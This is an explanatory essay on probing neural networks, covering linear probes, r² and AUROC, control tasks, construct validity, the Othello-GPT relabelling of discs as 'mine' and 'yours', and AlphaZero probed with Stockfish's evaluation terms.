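# Probing neural networks for concepts that have no ground-truth labels

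## Probes, concepts and labels

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries about its input. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. As it turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output, it computes other long lists of numbers, and nothing indicates what these represent. To find out whether the lists contain a word's part of speech, a researcher collects many words with their parts of speech, records the numbers the network computes for each word, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict the part of speech from those numbers. If the probe also does well on words left out of its training, the researcher has some reason to think the numbers contain the information.

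Training a probe requires labels, which record whether, or how strongly, a concept is present in each example. Linguists have supplied large collections of text labelled with parts of speech. Other concepts, such as how safe a king is in a chess position or how well a language model is faring, have no ground truth, meaning labels whose correctness does not depend on whose judgement one uses. To probe for these concepts, researchers adopt a labelling rule, which may be a formula, an expert's judgement, a keyword search or any other procedure that turns examples into labels. A probe trained this way learns to reproduce the rule. It is much harder to establish whether the network itself draws the same distinction.

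### Activations and linear probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. The main body of the network in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has 20 layers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues worked with activations of 16,384 numbers each, 256 for every square of the board.

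The most common probe is linear. Its formula is

prediction = w·z + b

where z is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in z by its weight and add up the products. With a toy activation of three numbers, z = (2, 0, 1), weights w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −0.5, the prediction is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. For a yes-or-no concept the probe passes this sum through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists in finding the w and b that bring the predictions closest to the labels on a set of examples. The network stays exactly as it was, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many different points.

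Their experiments help to show what a probe measures. They attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and used the picture categories it had learned as the probes' labels. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation pictures. The error fell almost continuously from layer to layer, reaching 31% at the last one. Layers can only rearrange or lose the information in the pixels, so the error falls because later layers arrange that information in a way that lets a weighted sum separate the categories more accurately.

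A linear probe measures how accessible a piece of information is, which is why the probe is kept simple. An open file or a mate threat can in principle be computed from the board alone, so a powerful enough probe could compute the concept itself without relying on the network's own computation.

### Scoring a probe

A probe with 16,384 weights can fit its training examples by chance, so researchers score it on held-out examples, which are not used in training. For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues trained on 100,000 positions and tested on another 30,000. They also added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Decodability is how accurately a probe predicts held-out labels, and two measures of it recur.

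For numerical labels the usual measure is r², the coefficient of determination. It compares the probe's errors with the errors of someone who always guesses the average label:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their average)

Suppose four held-out positions have labels 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 3, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20. If the probe predicts 1, 1, 5 and 5, each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors sum to 4 and r² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Perfect predictions would give an r² of 1, and guessing 3 every time would give 0. A probe with a larger total squared error than that guess gets a negative r².

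For yes-or-no labels, many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it.

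### Three kinds of chess concept

A file is one of the eight columns of a chessboard, and it is open when no pawn stands on it. The definition and the position determine the label, so anyone who can read a chess position will agree on which files are open, and a few lines of code can label a million positions without significant errors.

A composite concept combines several checkable facts with a judgement of how much each counts. One example is the threats score in Stockfish, a chess engine. In the version that McGrath and colleagues used, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, and it includes a single number for the threats in a position. That number depends both on facts, such as whether a knight attacks an undefended rook, and on a judgement of how much that attack is worth compared with an attack on a pawn. Two people could therefore agree about every attack on the board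 and still arrive at different totals.

Chess players say a side has the initiative when it makes threats and the other side has to respond. If White has given up a pawn for active pieces, one grandmaster might say White has the initiative because Black will be answering threats for the next five moves. Another might disagree because accurate defence leaves Black safe and a pawn ahead. Better weights won't resolve this disagreement, because the two grandmasters already agree about the moves and differ only over whether "initiative" means making threats now or having lasting pressure.

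In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) separate the two sorts of dispute when discussing measurement in the social sciences. People who share an understanding of a concept can argue about how to turn it into a number, as the two people counting threats do. People may also understand the concept itself in different and sometimes conflicting ways, which makes it "essentially contested". Their main example is fairness. They conclude that anyone who measures a contested concept should say which understanding the measurement follows. For a probe, that means saying whose idea of the initiative went into the labels.

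### Where the labels come from

A formula is the most convenient source of labels because it can label any number of examples consistently, but the choice of formula is arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues, who used Stockfish 8, acknowledge that another engine or another version of Stockfish would have given different values, and that no individual grandmaster's assessment matches Stockfish's.

Experts can label concepts for which nobody has written a formula, but they are slow, and it is often unclear what a given rating is based on. Collecting expert opinion from written commentary takes less effort. For example, a keyword search through annotated games will find positions where a commentator wrote "initiative". But the search counts every position without the word as a negative, even though the commentator may have found something else more interesting to write about.

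A judge model is a language model instructed to label examples in place of an expert. It is fast, but its labels need checking as much as a person's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines whether such judges' scores are stable and whether they measure the intended quality, as social scientists do for any instrument. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had two language models vet edited texts, and their agreement was only poor to moderate.

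Finally, the labels can come from the model being studied. A researcher might ask a language model whether a statement is true and use its answer as the label. These labels at least reflect the model rather than somebody else's theory. But the model computes its answer from its late activations, so a probe on those activations should easily predict the answer even if it hasn't found a representation of truth.

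One widely used technique defines a concept by a set of examples rather than by an explicit rule. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents the concept as a direction called a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the network's activations for the two sets apart. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them, so it is the w of a linear probe. The analyst can then measure how the network's score for "zebra" changes when an activation moves a small step in that direction. The share of zebra pictures for which the score rises measures how much the striped direction matters to the zebra class.

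The technique always returns a vector, even when the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only those vectors whose results differed consistently from an even split. This guards against meaningless concepts, but not against examples that share features the analyst didn't intend. When they used a vector learned from pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

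The same thing can happen with wording in language models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a direction meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Researchers obtain this direction by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël changed only the wording for ordinary use, which the researcher chooses, and kept the tasks, the models and the test-announcing wording the same. Across four models of one family, this changed the correlation between the score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models is very few for a correlation, but the slopes held up when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test items, so chance in the choice of items is not a good explanation for the reversal.

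### What a low or a high score leaves open

A probe for threats may score badly because the network doesn't compute threats. The network may also compute them but store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a network has one number per square, which is positive when the enemy queen is on that square and can be captured. Together these numbers contain complete information about whether the queen can be captured, but a probe pushed to use few weights will keep only the squares where queens can most often be captured and miss the rest. A third possibility is that the network computes every threat but weighs them differently from Stockfish, in which case the low score reflects that difference in evaluation.

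These possibilities call for different conclusions, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, quotes early studies that took low accuracy to mean that the property was missing from the network. That inference is risky even for a concept with ground truth, because of the storage problem, and riskier for a composite concept, because the labels themselves may follow a different standard.

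A high score is also hard to interpret. The probe may have learned the concept or a correlate of it, and held-out examples don't help distinguish these cases, because they come from the same collection and contain the same correlation. Klein gives a short algebraic example. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it doesn't, and let N be 1 when the review praises the food and 0 when it doesn't. Food sentiment is a nuisance here, meaning an attribute distinct from the concept that may be correlated with it in the labelled data. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe gives reviews that praise the service a score of 1 or 1.5 and all others a score of 0 or 0.5. Both probes therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, and both have an AUROC of exactly 1. But the second probe's score changes when someone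 rewrites a review to add or remove praise for the food. In experiments with texts rewritten this way, Klein found real probes that behave like the second one.

Even when a probe has found only the concept, the network may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and others in which a network learned its task from data where some property never varied, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict it. Being able to decode a concept is therefore not enough to show that it is one of the model's own categories, which is what many researchers would like to establish. Such a category is a distinction that the network draws and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

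### Control tasks

The probe may still have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb and ignore the word's role in the sentence. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

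They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer, in effect a small neural network, scored about the same on the real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags alone would not have shown this difference between the probes.

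*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity, arguing that giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language and leaves a rather trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone. Control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes were applied to a network with random weights, so it must depend partly on how easily the word's identity can be read from an activation. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers fits this. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), which they thought might be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. I think selectivity is still useful, but it depends on both the probe and the activations.

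Chess positions rarely repeat, so a probe has no vocabulary to memorise. As a simpler control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number attached to each position. They also trained probes on the raw board to see what the network's computation added.

Controls that use random labels address meaningless labels, but they don't help when labels are meaningful and mean something other than what the researcher supposes. For example, if somebody mixed up the columns and trained a "service" probe on food ratings, the probe could pass every test with random labels.

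### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks were probed. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score measures the concept it is meant to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that the question arises whenever no available standard is good enough to define the quality of interest. One of their examples is a test for "compulsive rigidity" that looks at whether patients count the dots in a figure. A psychologist might check the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. But if the psychiatrist rated an otherwise easygoing patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, it is hard to see why straightening blotters should be the standard for judging the dot-counting test. Expert labels raise the same problem for a probe, because they may not measure the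 concept any better than the probe does.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity comes in degrees and needs several sorts of evidence. Measurements should agree with other sound measurements of the same concept (convergent validity), and they should vary with a different concept no more than the relation between the two concepts warrants (discriminant validity). Their example is American health programmes that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Agreement between measures can also mislead if they share a flaw. For example, two chess formulas that weigh threats by the same convention would agree for that reason alone.

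A measure can still become better than the labels it started from, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with touch. They now trust thermometers over touch because the readings gave consistent melting points, correlated with gas pressure and eventually fitted a theory of heat. A probe trained on one engine's formula for king safety might likewise track king safety better than the formula does. But a researcher would need evidence from outside the formula to show this, and held-out labels wouldn't provide it because they come from the formula too.

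## Othello: the same board labelled in two ways

In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines what is on every square, so the labels black, white and empty have a ground truth. But these labels led researchers to a wrong conclusion about how a network represents the board. Probing with a second, equally correct set of labels overturned that conclusion.

### A network trained on lists of moves

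Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the mover then flips the trapped discs. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so knowing who placed it is not enough to know its current colour.

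Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It is a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the network was trained only to predict the next square. Nobody gave it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, although none of the test sequences were in its training data.

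They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares, only modestly better than the 26.7% for the best linear probe on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine numbers in ways that a weighted sum can't, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network.

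*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a common worry about powerful probes, that the probe may have computed the board itself. The poor results on the untrained network count against this, and Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing the activations. They adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output matched a changed board, for example one with a white disc turned black, and then ran the rest of the network. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the same edited boards. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59).

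The network's moves therefore depend on the information the probe found. Because only the non-linear probes recovered the board accurately, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine, theirs and empty

The first sign of another explanation came from a single neuron. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

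Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player to move. The change loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. But the linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% with the old labels to 99.6% with the new ones, slightly above the 98.7% that the best non-linear probe achieved with the old labels. Even at the earliest layer they tested, the linear probe reached 90.9%.

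The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at every layer. This replaced Li and colleagues' step-by-step adjustment and worked equally well, with 0.10 errors per position compared with 0.12 for the older method. Without any edit, there were 2.72 errors per position.

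The similar error rates show that an intervention can succeed even when the researchers are mistaken about the form of the representation, as Li and colleagues were. With Black to move, turning a disc black and turning it into "mine" are the same change, so a successful edit in one position can't decide between the two codings. Comparing positions with different sides to move gives better evidence. Nanda and colleagues found, for instance, that some attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier moves, draw only on the mover's own past moves or only on the opponent's. These heads switch between the odd-numbered and the even-numbered moves each time the turn passes.

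Researchers had disagreed about what the result would be. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying representation was linear and that the non-linear probe was doing further computation on it. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, had expected the representation to be non-linear.

### Why the first labels fail

Take one square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Finally, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = m·s, as the four possible cases show:

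| Side to move | Owner of the disc | m | s | c = m·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mover | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mover | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores m along some direction, and a linear probe tries to predict c from it. The weight that minimises the squared error is the covariance of c with m, divided by the variance of m. The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and with E standing for an average over all positions it is

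Cov(c, m) = E[c·m] − E[c]·E[m]

Because m² is always 1, c·m = m²·s = s. The first term is therefore E[s], which is zero if each side is to move equally often. If s is also independent of m, meaning that the mover owns the disc just as often when Black is to move as when White is, then E[c] = E[m]·E[s] = 0 and the second term is also zero. The covariance and the best weight are then zero, so the probe cannot use this direction to predict colour, even though the direction encodes ownership perfectly.

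The two halves of the data cancel out. When Black is to move, c equals m and the covariance is positive, but when White is to move, c equals −m and the covariance is negative by the same amount. Nanda saw this directly after training a separate probe for each side. The probe trained only on positions with Black to move was almost perfectly accurate on those positions, and it worked fairly well with White to move once he reversed its output. The directions the two probes learned were nearly negatives of each other.

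A linear probe still fails if it is given s as well as m. It would have to compute a·m + b·s + d and get a positive result in the two black rows of the table and a negative result in the two white rows. But the results for the two black rows add up to 2d, and so do the results for the two white rows, and 2d can't be both positive and negative. A non-linear probe can check whether m and s have the same sign. Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do this. If so, the non-linearity came from converting the network's coding into the researchers' labels.

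Empty squares get the same label either way, since a square is empty no matter whose turn it is. That explains how a linear probe with the old labels could still reach 75%. Ignoring passes, 59 squares are empty after the first move and one is empty after the 59th, so on average 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. A probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time. Li and colleagues' best linear probe did somewhat better, at 79.6%, so the activations must contain some other information about colour.

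### What later work adds

One clue to a disc's colour is who placed it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary classifiers on a summary of the moves that records who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. These classifiers don't use the network's activations, so their score is a floor that a probe should beat before anyone credits the network with tracking the board. With black, white and empty as labels, the floor was 80% and a linear probe on the activations scored only 74%. With the relative labels, the floor was 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

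This supports the relabelling and makes the earlier results look weaker. An accuracy of 74% on a problem with three possible answers was worse than a summary of the moves could achieve without the network. Even a non-linear probe with the old labels closed only 45% of the gap, though Garg trained on fewer positions than the original studies did, which probably lowered that probe's score. The floor also depends on what the summary includes, and a summary that roughly estimated flips would raise it.

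Other researchers have checked whether the finding depends on this one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear encodings of the board that influenced the predicted moves at certain layers. In the deeper models, these encodings generally became stronger in later layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained a range of language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board from moves alone.

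In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the game itself. In one variant the mover flips only the outermost trapped discs, and in another the trapped discs are removed from the board. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and empty in every variant. They also trained networks on two games at once, and found that directions learned from one game's boards could change the network's moves in the other game almost as well as directions learned from that other game. In a further variant they kept the rules but shuffled the symbols that stand for the squares. The probe directions for the normal and shuffled games then had almost nothing in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean the same direction). After a rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

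The relative coding is therefore not specific to one game's rules, but all these games treat the two players alike. If every disc on an Othello board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that codes discs by owner needs to learn only one set of rules. The experiments don't show which coding a network would learn if Black and White had different rules.

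There is also some doubt about how much of the network's play depends on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by comparing the earliest layer at which their probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the moves sometimes came first, increasingly often as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But edits to the board after move 30 still changed the network's predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors per position against 1.99 without an edit. The board seems to be one of several things the network uses.

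A more serious objection concerns a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite work by Vafa and others which found that this version will predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that a network can predict legal moves and have a decodable board while probably relying on memorised statistics. The objection has less force for the version trained on random games, which did not show the same inconsistency. The championship version's board was also harder to decode, and Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong. Still, if the network's predictions for a position can depend on how it was reached, a probe that reads the position correctly each time doesn't fully explain the network's play.

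### The advantage of a true board

Nanda and colleagues describe the original mistake as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A person looking at the board sees black and white discs, so those were the obvious labels. In their example from physics, a network that predicts gravitational forces might store the square of the distance between two objects, because gravity depends on the squared distance. Someone probing that network for distance would call the representation non-linear, even though a probe for squared distance would show it to be linear.

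Researchers could find the mistake in Othello because every square has a true state. Both codings describe the same board and convert into each other exactly, so the rise in probe accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6% must mean that the second is closer to the way the network stores the board. Researchers have done the same kind of conversion for chess, recoding White and Black as "mine" and "opponent". If a formula gives a number for the safety of each king, replacing "White's king" with "the mover's king" changes only how the numbers are labelled.

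Changing the formula itself, by contrast, changes what the labels describe. If a probe for king safety scores badly, a researcher could give more weight to open files near the king and less to missing pawns, and keep adjusting until the score rises. King safety has no ground truth that could show whether the old or new labels were right. A higher score might mean that the researcher had found how the network evaluates king safety, or only that the new labels were easier to predict.

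## AlphaZero probed with Stockfish's evaluation terms

Unlike disc ownership in Othello, the safety of a king and the seriousness of a threat in chess aren't determined by the rules of the game. McGrath and colleagues took their labels for such concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, whose programmers had written a formula for each of them. Linear probes on AlphaZero's activations predicted Stockfish's overall score fairly well and its threats score rather badly. These results are not enough to conclude that AlphaZero agrees with Stockfish about positions in general or that it disagrees about threats.

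### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game for the player to move. The search explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Training on self-play games moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most, and its value towards the games' actual results.

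McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved copies at different stages so they could probe each one. They studied only the network, without the search.

The researchers chose AlphaZero because it was trained without human games. A language model can learn human concepts from human writing, and an image classifier from the categories people chose for its training pictures. If AlphaZero's activations contain something like king safety, the network must have learned it through self-play.

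### Stockfish's terms as labels

In this study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The definition covers judgements as well as facts, because a program can calculate a number for either.

The judgements come from Stockfish 8, released in 2016. Its evaluation function has 13 terms: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and the total. Nine have a value for White, a value for Black and the difference between them. The other four (material, imbalance, pawns and the total) have only the difference. Each value has a middle-game version, an endgame version and a blend of the two that depends on how far the game has progressed. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 93 concepts. McGrath and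 colleagues concentrated on the blended differences because Stockfish uses these in its evaluation.

A University of Vermont page reproduces some of Stockfish's code for the middle-game score. The code subtracts Black's value from White's for most terms and adds up the results. The mobility term depends on how many squares the pieces attack. King safety depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it, and several penalties.

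The threats term scores threats using fixed numbers in the code. *Added an eval hash to SF*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, quotes some of these numbers from a later version of Stockfish. In the middle game, a knight or bishop gets 88 points for attacking a rook and 79 for attacking a queen. In the endgame, it gets 119 for the rook and 161 for the queen. Programmers choose such numbers to make the whole engine play well, so the weights in one term may compensate for something that another term leaves out. The threats score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how serious anyone thinks the threats are.

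McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 functions themselves. Most of these record facts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn. A few record whether the next move in the game captured a piece on a particular square. These don't fit the study's own definition of a concept, because they depend on the player's choice as well as the position.

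The researchers used Stockfish 8 so that they could relate their results to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan about AlphaZero's style of play. A much newer version would not have worked, because current versions of Stockfish have no king-safety or threats term from which to take labels. A small neural network became Stockfish's main evaluation in 2020, and the developers removed the hand-written function in 2023 (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). That paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, uses the same Stockfish terms to study the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero.

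### A probe for every layer and training step

The positions come from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive of human play. McGrath and colleagues calculated the labels and activations for every position in these games, removed duplicates and drew random samples. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for rarer concepts. Using human games kept the set of positions fixed. Positions from self-play would have changed as AlphaZero improved, so a rising score might have reflected easier positions.

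For a numerical concept, training the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

where z is the activation and c is the label. The first part is the prediction error. The second part is the penalty on weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A weight stays at zero unless using it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so the probe ends up using only a small share of the 16,384 numbers in an activation. The researchers tried a few values of λ and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of positions.

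The score for a numerical concept is the probe's r². For a yes-or-no concept, it is twice the probe's accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained a separate probe for each of 209 concepts on the raw input and at each of 20 layers, for every saved copy of the network. That comes to more than 4,000 probes per copy. The paper shows the results for each concept (the "what") in a what-when-where plot. One axis is the training step ("when"), the other is the layer ("where"), and the height at each point is the probe's score on held-out positions.

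Two edges of the plot serve as controls. At layer 0, the probe is applied to the raw board, so a high score means the concept needs no computation by the network. At step 0, the network still has random weights. This control is necessary because even a random network turns the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 mixtures of them, some of which might help a linear probe by chance. If a score inside the plot is well above both edges, training must have made the concept easier to read. The control probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere.

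In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues also interpret r² more formally, as proportional to the amount of information usable by an observer who can compute only weighted sums.

### Which concepts the probes could predict

The probes predicted Stockfish's total score better than the researchers expected. From the tenth layer onwards, r² was above 0.75 in networks with at least 64,000 training steps. It was very low early in training, began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000.

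Scores for many other concepts also stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they increased over the first layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. A second training run from a different random starting point produced much the same plots, so the pattern isn't specific to one run.

Some factual concepts were easy to predict, including whether the player to move is in check and whether that player can capture the opponent's queen. The score for a mate threat kept rising through all the layers. The function for this concept checks whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, so predicting it requires something equivalent to looking one move ahead. McGrath and colleagues take the rising score as a sign that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's next move.

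Other facts were hard to predict, especially those about pawns, such as how many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. These labels have a ground truth, so a difference in judgement can't explain the low scores. The researchers suggest that the penalty on weights caused these scores, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and a probe needs many weights to keep track of them all.

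DeepMind has not released the network, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on AlphaZero. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated some of them on Leela Chess Zero networks with almost the same architecture and found a "striking similarity" to the original plots. They tested random labels and eight yes-or-no concepts, such as being in check or having two pawns on the same file. None of the eight comes from Stockfish's evaluation function. The replication therefore supports the results for checkable facts, but it doesn't test those for threats or king safety.

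### Threats and material

For Stockfish's threats term, r² was relatively low even at its highest. In well-trained networks, it peaked in an early layer and dropped sharply in later layers. Over the course of training, it rose as AlphaZero became stronger and eventually fell.

McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero values threats differently from Stockfish, or stores them in a form that a probe with few weights can't fully decode. They think the second explanation is at least partly right, because the probes could predict more specific threats, such as a mate threat or a possible queen capture. These results do suggest that the network computes threats of some kind. But Stockfish's term covers threats to pieces, including undefended pieces and pawn advances that would attack something more valuable, and doesn't include mate threats. AlphaZero's activations may contain the specific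 threats the researchers tested but lack some of the ones Stockfish counts.

Two other terms, material and imbalance, also became less predictable in the later layers of well-trained networks. Imbalance compares the two sides' combinations of pieces, for example by rewarding two bishops over a bishop and a knight. Sadler and Regan had already argued from AlphaZero's games that it treats material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues regard the drop in predictability after 100,000 training steps as evidence of the same difference inside the network.

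However, they also give a more ordinary explanation for all these drops. The network may calculate a quantity in its early layers, use it to compute something else, and then discard it or store it in a form a linear probe can't read. Even a network that valued imbalances exactly as Stockfish does could discard that subtotal after using it. The drop in r² fits both explanations, so it adds little to the evidence from the games.

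A simpler measure of material shows how much the scores depend on the probe. The researchers also counted material the way beginners learn to, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Probes could predict either player's total from every layer, including the raw board, and at every stage of training. Yet they could predict the difference between the two totals only after training. This seems odd at first, because subtracting the probe for one player's total from the probe for the other's gives a probe for the difference.

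This probably happens because r² measures a probe's error relative to the variance of what it predicts. Both totals fall as pieces leave the board, so each total varies a lot while the difference usually stays small. Suppose each total has a variance of 100, the difference has a variance of 4, and the two probes have unrelated errors with an average squared error of 2 each. Each probe then has an r² of 1 − 2/100 = 0.98. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives an average squared error of 2 + 2 = 4, so r² for the difference is 1 − 4/4 = 0. The small errors that the penalty introduces therefore barely lower r² for the totals but can lower it greatly for the difference. Stockfish's threats score is also a difference between the two sides, so some of its low r² may have the same cause.

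### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

A probe's errors may be noise, or they may have something in common. McGrath and colleagues looked for common features in the errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. They used the tenth layer of the fully trained network, where this probe was most accurate, and selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000.

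In 12 of these positions, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Players rarely leave their queen open to capture, so this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, and that they didn't adjust the cut-off. The outliers were also close together on a two-dimensional map of the activations.

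Suppose Black has just taken White's queen, and White is about to take Black's in return. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the current board, so it counts Black as a full queen ahead, even though the material will be level after White's next move. If AlphaZero's activations reflect the coming recapture, a probe that reads them will give a score much closer to level than Stockfish's.

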